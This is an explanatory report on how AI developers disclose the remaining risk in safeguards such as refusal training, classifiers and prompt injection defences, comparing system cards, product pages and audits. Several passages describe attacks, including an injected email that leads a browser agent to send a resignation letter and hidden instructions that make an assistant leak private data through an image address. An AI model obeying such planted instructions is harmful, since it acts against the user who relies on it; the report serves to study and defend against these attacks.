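# How AI developers should communicate residual risk in safety features

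## What residual risk is and who needs to know about it

Residual risk is the risk that remains after someone has taken measures against a danger. Engineers have long used the term for machinery, medical devices and electrical goods, and it also applies to AI products. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build in safeguards, which are features that prevent or limit harm. Some block requests for dangerous help, some protect a user's data from outside attackers, and some restrict what a teenager can see. No safeguard stops everything, so developers have to tell people which risks remain, and those people have to decide how much to rely on it.

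### How the standards define it

The broadest definition of residual risk, "risk remaining after risk treatment", comes from Guide 73, a vocabulary published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), applies this definition to AI. In that framework, risk depends on both the probability of an event and the size of its consequences, so a safeguard that seldom fails can still leave a large residual risk if each failure does great damage.

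The most developed rules are for medical devices, in the standard ISO 14971. According to *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971* (van Vroonhoven, 2022), the standard defines residual risk as the risk that remains after the manufacturer has put its control measures in place, and safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk". By these definitions, a manufacturer can call a device safe while knowing that it will injure some patients, but a customer who reads "safe" on a product page may well take it as a stronger assurance.

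The standard also lets manufacturers split the probability of harm into two factors, P = P1 × P2. P1 is the probability that a hazardous situation arises, and P2 is the probability that the situation then leads to harm. Suppose an AI agent, a model that clicks, types and sends messages on the user's behalf, reads the user's email. P1 is roughly the chance that it reads a message from an attacker, and P2 is the chance that it acts on that message and does damage. The developer can estimate much of P2 by testing the agent, but it can't determine P1 in the laboratory because P1 depends on who the user is and which accounts the agent can open.

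A note in IEC's *residual risk* (2013), a vocabulary entry from the International Electrotechnical Commission, also distinguishes the risk left after the designer's protective measures from the risk left after the user has added their own. An AI developer can state only the risk left after its own measures, and the user needs that statement to work out what to add.

Reducing a risk and disclosing what is left of it are separate tasks. Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer first tries to design the danger out, then adds protective measures such as covers and alarms, and relies on "information for safety" (warnings, instructions, training) only where those are not enough. Disclosure of residual risk is in addition to these three steps. Van Vroonhoven describes information for safety as instructive and disclosure as descriptive. "Do not reuse this single-use device" tells the user how to prevent a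 harm. "Skin reddening can occur after radiation therapy" describes a harm that may occur even with correct use, and helps the user decide whether to use the device at all. The European Union's medical device law, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), has the same structure. It lists three steps for reducing risk, the last of which is warnings and training, followed by a separate sentence: "Manufacturers shall inform users of any residual risks."

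*Medical devices* (2019), CEN's European edition of ISO 14971:2019, merges the disclosure requirements into one and places it after the manufacturer has judged the overall residual risk acceptable. A manufacturer therefore cannot make an unacceptable product acceptable by disclosing its risks. The judgment covers overall risk because several small risks, each tolerable alone, can add up to a large one.

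The EU's AI Act applies much of this scheme to the systems it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 9* page, a provider must judge the residual risk acceptable for each hazard and overall, and must work through design, mitigation and information in that order. The provider gives the information to deployers, the organisations that use the system. Article 9 itself has no equivalent of the free-standing sentence in the medical device law.

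The medical comparison is limited because attackers change their methods in response to a defence, whereas a side effect such as skin reddening from radiotherapy does not adapt to improvements in the machine. Van Vroonhoven notes that risk managers usually exclude sabotage as unforeseeable, but that hacking can be foreseen and so may belong in the analysis. It plainly belongs in the analysis of AI safeguards, and because attackers adapt, a statement of residual risk can go out of date even if the product does not change.

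### The safeguards and the ways past them

Two safeguards are aimed mainly at people who want to misuse a model. In refusal training, the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests. A classifier is a separate automated system that checks requests or outputs and blocks those it flags as harmful, so it can catch some of what the model fails to decline.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Suppose a school's homework helper is instructed not to write essays for pupils, but it writes one when a pupil claims to be a teacher who needs a sample answer for a lesson. A universal jailbreak is far more serious for the developer because it works across a wide range of harmful tasks, rather than against one rule like the pupil's trick.

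Prompt injection is a different kind of attack, and its victim is usually the user. An attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file, and an agent that reads it follows them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a demonstration with Atlas, the company's web browser with a built-in agent. A language model that OpenAI had trained to find such weaknesses planted an email in the user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email, treated its instructions as authoritative and resigned on the user's behalf.

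Developers use several defences. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* describes training the model on simulated web pages that contain injected instructions and rewarding it for refusing them. It also describes classifiers that scan all untrusted content before the model processes it. Permission prompts require the agent to ask the user for confirmation before it makes a purchase or sends an email. Parental controls let a parent restrict a child's account, for instance by switching off features or setting hours of use. Teen protections apply stricter content rules to users whom the developer knows or estimates to be under 18.

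Safeguards differ in who bears the residual risk and what anyone can do about it. If a classifier fails to stop a jailbreak, the harm may fall on people who have never used the product, and ordinary customers can do nothing to prevent it. A failed prompt injection defence puts the customer's own mail or money at risk, but the customer can do a lot to protect them.

The medical standard separates disclosure of residual risk from information for safety. AI developers already write both, though often on one page. OpenAI discloses that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and later in the same post it gives information for safety, advising users to keep the agent logged out of sites it does not need, check confirmation requests carefully and give narrow instructions. Readers who see only the advice may suppose that following it removes the danger, although OpenAI does warn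 that narrow instructions do not eliminate the risk. Disclosure without advice leaves readers aware that something can go wrong but not of what to do about it. Anthropic's remark that "no browser agent is immune to prompt injection" is an example, although the company presents it alongside a test result.

### Who reads the statement, and where

Five kinds of reader have a decision to make, and each tends to meet the developer's claims in a different place.

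| Reader | Decision | Where they are likely to look |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer | Shall I let the agent read my email? | In-product notice, announcement |
| Business deploying the model | Can I put this in front of customers, and what checks must I add? | Announcement, system card |
| Security team | Which accounts, sites and tools may the agent reach? | System card |
| Parent | Can my child use this alone? | Help page |
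| Regulator | Has the company reduced the risk enough, and are its public claims true? | All of them |

A system card is the long technical document that a developer publishes with a model to report tests, risks and safeguards. An announcement is a post that launches a feature and also serves as marketing. Help pages explain settings to people who look for them, while an in-product notice appears on the screen at the moment of use. Medical device makers call such material "accompanying documentation", which ISO (2019) defines broadly enough to include anything that informs the user about safe use, including sounds and images. Under that definition, a one-line notice beside a button is as much a part of the safety documentation as a 200-page system card, and consumers are more likely to see the notice.

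Residual risk is particularly difficult for businesses that deploy an AI system to judge. NIST points out that the developer often does not know how others will use the system, and that those others may not realise their use carries risks the developer never considered. Working out the residual risk therefore requires both the developer's knowledge of how the safeguard performed in tests and the deployer's knowledge of how the system will be used.

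NIST warns that people may assume AI systems work well in all settings, so users who aren't told about a safeguard's limits may assume it has none. NIST also says that documenting residual risk requires providers to think through the risks of their product, a benefit that doesn't depend on the reader.

### Appropriate reliance

A good statement of residual risk should help readers rely on a safety feature neither too much nor too little. This goal comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviewed research on why people use automatic systems badly, found both kinds of error, and called for "appropriate reliance", which avoids them. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills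 rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefit of them.

More recent writers define the term at the level of individual cases. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, say people rely appropriately when they can tell correct AI advice from incorrect and act on the difference. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) uses much the same definition. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts experimental outcomes into four groups by whether the person or the AI was right at the start and whether the person then changed their mind. Safeguards need a slightly different sorting because the user has no first answer of their own to compare. We can sort these cases by whether the safeguard works in the case at hand and whether the user relies on it or takes precautions. The table applies this to an agent with access to email.

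| | User relies on the safeguard | User takes precautions |
|---|---|---|
| **Safeguard works in this case** | Appropriate reliance: the agent ignores the hidden instruction and the user saves an hour | Under-reliance: the user sorts the mail by hand for nothing |
| **Safeguard fails in this case** | Over-reliance: the agent forwards confidential mail to a stranger | Appropriate precaution: the user had kept the agent out of that mailbox, so it had nothing to forward |

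The table classifies cases by their outcome, but users have to decide on precautions before they know the outcome. If a safeguard fails with probability p in a certain kind of case, a failure costs L, and a precaution that would prevent the loss costs c, the precaution is worth taking whenever p × L is greater than c. Suppose that a safeguard fails in one email task in 10,000 and that a failure would cost the user $20,000. The expected loss is $2 per task, so a ten-second check of each outgoing message is probably worthwhile, even though it will be unnecessary 9,999 times in 10,000. Developers should not treat that check as under-reliance that needs correcting. To decide whether a precaution is worthwhile, the user needs some idea of p and L for the kind of task involved.

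General trust in the product is no substitute for knowing where the safeguard fails. If a safeguard works in 90 of 100 tasks, a user who relies on it in 90 tasks chosen at random will, on average, be exposed in nine of the ten tasks where it fails and take needless precautions in nine where it works. More trust reduces needless precautions but increases exposure to failures, and less trust does the reverse. If the user knows that the failures are the ten tasks involving attachments from strangers, they can avoid both errors by taking precautions only in those tasks, without changing their overall level of trust.

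In Lee and See's terms, the first of these two users has good calibration, meaning that their level of trust matches the system's capability. The second also has functional specificity, meaning that their trust follows the capability of particular functions. Lee and See add temporal specificity, for trust that keeps up with changes over time, which is hard to achieve with AI products because their defences change. OpenAI, for example, sent a retrained model to all Atlas users after its own automated attacker had found a new class of injections, so any trust a user had formed a month earlier was based on a different defence.

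Trust is also different from reliance, which is a behaviour rather than an attitude. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) observe in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. A consumer with 400 unread messages may doubt an agent and still let it handle the inbox. A warning that only makes people uneasy might therefore not change their behaviour. Developers also can't assume that a well-meant intervention will help. Among the 22 experiments they reviewed, Raees and Papangelis counted seven in which the intervention improved appropriate reliance, five in which it made matters worse and six in which it had no clear effect.

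Those experiments mostly concern advice, which a user can look at before accepting. A safeguard gives the user much less to inspect. The injected instruction may be in white text on a white background, the user can't see the classifier run, and a failure can look like an ordinary task until the damage appears. The user therefore has to judge in advance which kinds of cases the safeguard handles, relying mostly on what the developer has said. A vague warning ("AI can make mistakes") and a confident claim ("protected against prompt injection") both apply equally to every case, so either can leave the user unable to tell when the safeguard works and when it fails.

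## What AI developers now publish about the limits of their safeguards

The large developers now publish a lot about their safeguards. OpenAI released a short safety summary and a system card with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and the card's change log had six entries by the end of the month.

Developers have not always published these documents promptly. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, Google's equivalent of a system card, although the company had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations. Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that a card was coming. By November, Google DeepMind had published the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), which it presented as fuller than its earlier cards. A card published weeks after launch is little help to a business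 that must decide in launch week whether to switch models.

### Six questions put to four documents

To decide how far to rely on a safeguard, a reader needs to know what threat it addresses, how often it fails, how the developer tested it, which gaps the developer knows about, what to do about them, and how old the information is. The table compares four documents on these points. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a seven-point summary, and the prompt injection section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) both concern GPT-6 Astra. The other two are OpenAI's December 2025 post about its Atlas browser and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a model it sells for difficult technical work.

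| Question | OpenAI: safety overview | OpenAI: card, prompt injection section | OpenAI: Atlas post | Anthropic: Fable 5.2 page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the threat? | Yes: jailbreaks, prompt injection, harmful cyber actions | Yes, with the harms tested | Yes, with a worked example | Cyberattacks and bioweapons, but not prompt injection |
| Gives a figure? | None for attacks | Yes | No | None for the safeguards |
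| States the test conditions? | In outline | Mostly | Describes the test attacker but gives no results | Refers to the system card |
| Lists known gaps? | One, in monitoring | Only as a remaining success rate | Yes, a permanent one | No |
| Tells the reader what to do? | No | No | Yes, three steps | Only what to do when a safeguard gets in the way |
| Gives a date? | Publication date | Publication date and change log | Publication date | No |

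None of the four publications includes both figures and advice. The Atlas post describes precautions consumers can take, but not how often they would matter. The card's section on prompt injection reports how often attacks succeeded in a test, but security teams must work out the precautions themselves.

Anthropic's page for Fable 5.2 gives more detail about the model's capabilities than about how well its safeguards work. It lists scores on fourteen benchmarks, most of them to a tenth of a percentage point, with footnotes on the model's effort level and whether its safeguards were switched on. Its only description of how well the safeguards work is that they are "robust". Anthropic is more informative about what users will notice, explaining that when a safeguard flags a question about biology or cybersecurity, a less capable model usually answers instead.

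OpenAI handles dates best, and its card's change log shows why they matter. On 9 September the company expanded its account of what the alignment tests could not establish, adding that an absence of observed failures does not prove reliability in other settings. On 22 September it corrected health scores that a misconfigured test had produced. Anyone who saved the card on launch day has the wrong scores and a less complete account of the limits, but can learn this from the log. The short summary is less reliable in this respect. The copy reprinted in the card has an extra sentence directing readers to the limits of the alignment tests, but the standalone version, dated 3 September, does not. Far more people read the short document than the long one, so companies that publish both have to keep both up to date.

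Updates also come as separate documents. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists GPT-6.1 Terra as an addendum to the Astra card, and an October update to GPT-6 Luna as an addendum to the Luna card. This keeps the history clear, but a business using one of the later models has to read the original card and its addenda together to learn what applies.

The figures in OpenAI's card are good, but they need careful reading because they describe different versions of the product. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the classifiers that protect it in ordinary use. It ran its tests for teenage users with the teen protections on, and an outside firm's prompt injection test used a version with safeguards enabled. OpenAI labels each of these, so the card is not misleading, but a reader who copies two figures without their labels may be comparing the model alone with a protected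 version. OpenAI says the classifiers make successful jailbreaks "much more difficult" but gives no figure for this in the jailbreak section, so the section doesn't show how well users are protected against them.

OpenAI also warns repeatedly that its error rates do not represent average use, because it deliberately chose hard cases. The warning is fair and will reassure someone asking ordinary questions, but it should reassure a security team much less, because attackers' requests differ from average use.

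The card's text can describe results more favourably than its tables do. In simulated workplaces, OpenAI tested how often Astra caused harm by accident, with and without a confirmation policy, a set of rules about when the model must stop and ask the user. According to the text, the policy further reduced the rate of bad outcomes. The overall rate did fall, from 3.4% to 3.0%, and unauthorised transactions fell from 6.8% to 4.3%. But the rate at which the model sent data where it should not have gone was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it, a difference small enough that it may well be chance. Users who rely on confirmation prompts to keep confidential files from leaking would still want to know that this test found no such benefit.

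### One defence, from system card to help page

Prompt injection in browser agents is a useful case to compare across documents because it matters to consumers, businesses and security teams. OpenAI's fullest account is in the card, which separates direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, from indirect ones, in which the attack comes from a web page or email. People who use a browser agent need the figures for indirect attacks. The card reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of these in OpenAI's own automated test. On a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that builds tools for attacking AI systems, at least one indirect attack succeeded within 15 attempts in an estimated 8.5% of cases. The two results are far apart largely because the first counts individual attacks, while the second counts cases in which any of up to 15 attempts succeeded.

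The safety overview reduces all of this to a statement that Astra is "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It omits both figures, the distinction between direct and indirect attacks, and the list of harms that Gray Swan tested, which included data theft and unauthorised payments. The most serious omission is probably the number of attempts, because an attacker who can send one email can send fifteen. Only readers of the card learn that persistence matters.

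The Atlas post is written for users, though it dates from nine months before Astra and concerns an earlier model. OpenAI lists places where an agent may meet hidden instructions, including calendar invitations, shared documents and forum posts, and says that a successful attacker can do roughly what the user could do in the browser. It gives "review my emails and take whatever action is needed" as an example of an instruction that is too broad. Consumers can act on that example immediately, and the overview offers nothing similar.

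OpenAI also says in the post that its goal is for people to trust the agent as they would a "highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend". A few paragraphs later, it concedes that the problem will probably never go away. A hurried reader could easily mistake the goal for a description of the product.

In the summary of its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model had achieved the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection, but that sentence doesn't include how often the model failed. Anthropic also applied its findings on agents to Fable 5.

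The product page for Fable 5.2, a later model, does not mention prompt injection. It advertises a score of 89.3% on a test of computer use and describes the model as able to work for days and direct hundreds of other agents. An agent that works for days will read many pages written by strangers. Anthropic acknowledged in its post on browser use that no agent is immune to prompt injection, and the product page refers readers to the system card. But customers who don't already know about the hazard have no reason to look for information about it.

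Google's help page *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection* is the kind of document a consumer or parent is most likely to find. It compares prompt injection to phishing and malware, which most people have heard of, and explains how someone can become a victim through ordinary use, when an attacker shares a file or message and the user unwittingly includes it in a request to Gemini. This describes the danger more clearly than product pages usually do. In the title, however, only the word "help" suggests that some risk remains, and few people will take it to mean that the protection sometimes fails.

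In a June 2025 post about the same problem, Google described a defence-in-depth strategy that includes attack exercises, adversarial training and model hardening. Announcements often contain lists like this, which show that a company has made an effort but not how much risk remains, because a reader who knows there are six layers still doesn't know how often an attack gets through all of them.

### Five kinds of wording

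Most claims in these documents fall into five types: absolute, comparative, permanent-limit, quantified and generic. Each type lets readers make some decisions but not others.

Absolute wording uses verbs such as "prevent" and "block". Anthropic writes on its Fable 5.2 page that the model's safeguards "block or limit its performance" in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. This tells a biology company that the safeguards may interfere with some of its legitimate work, and the company can apply for access on different terms. But the wording doesn't indicate whether a determined attacker would get past the safeguards. The words "or limit" don't help much, since readers outside Anthropic can't tell from them which requests the safeguards stop and which merely get less useful answers.

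OpenAI made a more careful claim before Astra's release. The Hugging Face incident, which grew out of a test of models on difficult hacking problems, had raised doubts about OpenAI's controls. OpenAI wrote that, based on retrospective testing, it believed the safeguards in its public products at the time "would have prevented" the incident. That wording is still absolute, but OpenAI gave its evidence, presented the conclusion as a belief and limited the claim to one event. Readers can reasonably conclude that this failure was less likely in the public products, but not that the safeguards would stop the next one, which may be different.

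Launch documents most often use comparative wording. OpenAI's "significantly more robust" is one example, and Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) describes Gemini 2.5 as "our most secure model family to date". Customers who use the older model can conclude from such a claim that upgrading won't make them less secure, but they need more information to decide whether to give the new model access to their email. "Significantly more robust" could describe a fall in the share of attacks that succeed from 60% to 40%, or from 2% to 0.1%.

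OpenAI cautions that its scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched, and that readers should not generally compare scores across system cards. It has also retired two earlier prompt injection tests because recent models had reached the top of the scale. These are sound decisions for a laboratory, but a customer who has read "more robust" at three launches in a row cannot work out the total improvement.

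Developers also sometimes disclose that a new model does worse than earlier ones. In the card for Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests "somewhat more often than recent Claude models". It added that the safety instructions it supplies on its own website, claude.ai, improved the results. A business that builds its own product on the model may have to write equivalent instructions itself. OpenAI's safety overview likewise reports that Astra's monitorability (how well a monitor can tell from the model's written reasoning what it is doing) got worse. Including this in the summary matters because many people read no further and would otherwise assume that every safeguard had improved.

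The best example of a developer describing a limit as probably permanent is OpenAI's remark that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The remark is useful for long-term decisions, since a company that believes it will keep its payroll system away from browser agents permanently instead of waiting for a patch. It is nearly useless for decisions about current use, because it would be equally true if attacks succeeded half the time or once in a million attempts. OpenAI gives readers some sense of proportion by comparing prompt injection to online scams, which people live with by taking care. The comparison slightly overstates how well users can protect themselves, because they can see a scam email but may never see an injected prompt.

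Figures give readers the most useful information, provided they measure the right thing. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced that an update had cut biology-related fallbacks, in which the system switches to a weaker model, by about 85% in the company's tests. Someone who uses the model to understand lab results can decide from this that it is worth trying again. But the figure measures the drop in how often the safeguard interrupts people, most of whom meant no harm. Readers can't tell from it whether the looser safeguard also lets more dangerous requests through, which is the residual risk.

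Chatbot companies place the generic line "can make mistakes" near the text box, but it doesn't help anyone choose which answers to check. The phrase "robust safeguards" is just as generic, though it reassures users instead of warning them. A company could use either phrase for any of its products without running any tests.

The most useful statement will usually combine two or three of these types. For example, a short paragraph could include the card's figure, along with the permanent limit and three precautions from the Atlas post. OpenAI published the card and the post nine months apart, for different readers.

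### What audits find, and formats that might help

Researchers have begun to measure how much developers leave out. For *EVALUATION CARDS* (2026), Reuel, Chim and colleagues collected 101,955 published test results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and used software to check which facts accompanied each result.

Of 50,461 reported combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of the basic settings that another laboratory would need to repeat the test. These settings include the maximum length of the model's answer and its temperature, which controls how random the output is. Reports of agent tests also omitted, in every case, the plan the agent followed and the limits on its run. For 180 pairings of model and benchmark that both a developer and an outsider had reported, the outsiders supplied an average of 16.6% of the basic settings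 and the developers supplied none.

The benchmarks were also poorly documented, with a median completeness of 10.7% against the researchers' list of 28 items. For 98.2% of pairings, only one party had reported the result, so independent confirmation was rare. In 94 of the 181 groups where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold. The researchers did not account for random variation, so some of those differences probably mean little.

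These numbers describe the reporting of AI tests in general, so they should not be read as a judgment of safeguards. Reuel and colleagues found that developers were seldom the only source for safety benchmarks (0.8%) but more often for agent benchmarks (15.1%). A prompt injection test of a browser agent belongs to both categories. The data also came through automated converters, leaderboards and volunteers, so a setting that a developer mentions only in a footnote in a long PDF may count as missing. However, a setting that is so hard to find is not much more useful than a missing one to a reader who relies on the public record.

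The researchers built a reporting format to fill these gaps. It replaces a bare score with a path of up to five levels: the family of benchmarks, any composite index, the benchmark, the subset of questions and the metric. In their example, GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced section of the MATH-500 benchmark. A developer could similarly replace "significantly more robust to prompt injections" with a claim about 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's 2026 competitions, spread over coding, computer use and tool use, and the chance that at least one succeeds within 15 attempts.

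The format presents the same record in two views. The view for researchers lists missing settings by name. The view for regulators and general readers describes each missing setting in a plain sentence, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." For each benchmark, this second view also states what the benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended use. Developers could include those three notes in their announcements now, without adopting the rest of the format.

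*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), a separate proposal with a confusingly similar name, draws on a review of 68 papers on evaluation reporting. It proposes a short card with one row for safety tests and another for outside risk assessments, which lists the assessor's name, the risk, the result and a link. The paper includes cards filled in for real models. The card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, has "N.A" in every safety cell. The one for OLMo-2, from the Allen Institute for AI, has a safety score of 80.6 but doesn't indicate what the number is a percentage or average of. Readers are more likely to notice a missing test in a card like this, where it leaves a blank cell, than in a system card written as continuous prose.

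Dhar and colleagues also want developers to publish a process for challenging a claim, including a form, a responsible team and a timetable for replies. Their template would improve disclosure, but it has no row for what users should do about a risk. The medical standard asks for that separately, as "information for safety".

A complete form can be mistaken for good evidence. Reuel and colleagues list this among the limitations of their completeness score, which they describe as measuring "adequacy not rigor", and their format awards no grades. A developer that tested a classifier only on attacks used to train it could fill in every item truthfully, yet the result would reveal almost nothing about new attacks. The remedy is to check where the test came from. For instance, OpenAI disclosed that half of the prompts in its jailbreak tests of Astra came from an attacking program that had played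 no part in training, a detail more useful to a sceptical reader than many completed fields.

The AI researcher Cotra (2026) raised a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra argues that enthusiasm for auditors is premature because companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Cotra adds that it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or only taught them to do well on the tests. Both points are strong for the essay's subject, the risk of losing control of AI systems. They apply less to prompt injection, because another laboratory with the same 1,810 attacks could check OpenAI's result. Developers of consumer safeguards can already make falsifiable claims, but they often describe their safeguards with comparative adjectives instead.

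### Who else vouches for the claims

Outside assessors could check some of what readers can't. In September 2026 the largest developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose voluntary commitments include working with external auditors or evaluators. How far readers can rely on an assessor's report depends on what the assessor saw and who controlled the text. Both changed within a few weeks in Anthropic's recent work with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models.

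Under the older terms, which applied to the Mythos 5.1 card in September, METR (2026) drafted a summary of its findings, Anthropic reviewed it and could edit it, and METR approved the final version. METR worked mainly from material that Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. It also ran a few tests of its own, with ten working days of access to the model.

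A later METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), began under similar constraints. The reviewers had only Anthropic's internal report to work from, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They published the terms at the top of the review, so readers could judge how independent METR was.

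In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access like an employee's on 15 October and that METR would publish its own results. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the team has six people, with company hardware and desks, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the risk analysis. Anthropic said it does not simply publish everything because some of the information could help malicious people and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

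Anthropic can still redact any information that is not already public, but METR may disclose that redactions were made and whether its findings depended on the redacted information. The first results under these terms appeared on 5 November. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

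METR appears to have been free to reach its own conclusions. On the same day, it released its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models in question had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A developer with full control of the text would have been tempted to remove the point about the threshold.

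Readers still have to take the reasoning on trust. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. Another expert might well reach a different conclusion from such ambiguous evidence, but under the present terms no other expert can examine it. Because the redactions are disclosed, readers at least know that the record is incomplete.

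METR's recent work for Anthropic also covers only some of the risks, namely dangerous behaviour by the models themselves and the automation of AI research. It does not help a parent choosing settings or an office manager wondering whether an agent can safely open the post. Anthropic has also engaged other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture. The outside evidence on prompt injection in OpenAI's and Anthropic's cards comes from Gray Swan, but the companies report it in their own words. OpenAI gives a rate and a number of attempts, while Anthropic gives a ranking in its summary.

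## Stating what a safeguard is meant to stop

A safeguard's success rate means little unless the reader knows what the developer counted. When Anthropic restored access to Claude Fable 5 on 1 July 2026, it announced that a new classifier blocked a certain jailbreak in over 99% of cases. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the figure covers only that jailbreak, a prompting technique that Amazon researchers had found could make the model identify software vulnerabilities. A security manager could read this accurate statement and wrongly remember it as "Fable 5 blocks 99% of attacks". Anthropic expects people to find other jailbreaks, and the 99% figure doesn't measure how often those will succeed.

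Developers therefore have to state the scope of a claim before giving any number. Readers need to know which threat the safeguard addresses, which requests it should block or allow, and which products it runs in. Software security offers a model for writing this down.

### Boundaries and extra layers

*Security Servicing Criteria for Windows*, first published in 2018, explains how Microsoft decides whether to fix a reported weakness. The company considers whether the weakness defeats the purpose of a security boundary or security feature, and whether it is severe enough. If both are true, Microsoft intends to issue an update or guidance where "commercially reasonable". Otherwise, by default, it will only consider a change for the next version.

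A security boundary separates parts of a system with different levels of trust. Microsoft lists ten, including the one between user accounts, which stops one user from reading or altering another's data without authorisation. Microsoft commits to fixing flaws in these boundaries and in certain features, such as BitLocker, which encrypts a disk so that a thief cannot read it while the device is off. Defence-in-depth features add protection but may have built-in limits, and Microsoft does not plan to issue fixes when someone bypasses them. It lists sixteen of these, including User Account Control, which asks for an administrator's consent before a program changes the system.

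A reader could not tell Microsoft's security boundaries from its defence-in-depth features by their stated goals alone. Microsoft says that with Data Execution Prevention, a defence-in-depth feature, an attacker "cannot execute code from non-executable memory", and it uses the same "cannot" for its boundaries. Only a column headed "Intent is to service?" shows the difference, with a yes for the boundaries and a no for Data Execution Prevention. Microsoft also names three components that people often mistake for boundaries, and adds that nothing counts as a boundary unless the company has named it as one. AI developers should likewise say that a safeguard covers only what they have listed, because otherwise readers have to guess about everything else.

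An AI classifier is a defence-in-depth feature. Microsoft (2025) divides its defences against prompt injection into probabilistic ones, which make attacks less likely to succeed but may miss some, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. It describes its classifier, Prompt Shields, as probabilistic. Anthropic likewise calls Fable 5's combined safeguards "defense in depth", and thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

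Microsoft can leave a defence-in-depth feature in Windows unrepaired because an attacker who bypasses it must still break a boundary or trick somebody to do harm. A misuse classifier, by contrast, may have no boundary behind it. If a request gets past both the classifier and the model's refusal training, the model answers, and later monitoring can only limit the damage. The developer is then relying on the classifier as a boundary, although it is only as reliable as an extra layer. Such a developer should admit that some attacks will get through and commit to responding when they do. Anthropic has partly done this by promising to begin work immediately on the most severe jailbreaks.

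AI products can contain real boundaries too, and developers should describe these separately. Microsoft describes an attack in which hidden instructions make an assistant display a web image whose address contains the user's private data. When the browser fetches the image, it sends the data to the attacker. Microsoft blocked this way of leaking data deterministically, so it stays blocked even if the classifier misses the hidden instructions. In Outlook, Microsoft's Copilot assistant can draft an email, but the user has to approve and send it. A developer can say that such an assistant "cannot" send mail by itself, and should treat any exception as a defect. If the developer had only instructed the model to ask first, "cannot" would be wrong, because a model doesn't always follow its instructions.

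### What Fable 5's classifiers should block

In July 2026, Anthropic published an unusually detailed account of what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers are for. The subject is difficult because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. Both scan a company's code for weaknesses, defenders to fix them and attackers to break in. Anthropic trained the classifiers to distinguish four categories of request.

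| Category | Examples | Intended result | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything | Any answer |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot | Block until Anthropic can better verify who is asking | An answer, but not the blocking of a legitimate tester |
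| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools already find | Allow many requests, block a large fraction | Hard to say from a single case |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow | A block, though Anthropic expects some |

Suppose a bank hires a consultant to test its defences, and Fable 5 refuses to write an exploit for the job. The classifier has worked as Anthropic intended, even though the consultant has done nothing wrong. If the same consultant can't get help installing a patch, the classifier has made a mistake. Without the categories, both refusals would look like the same fault.

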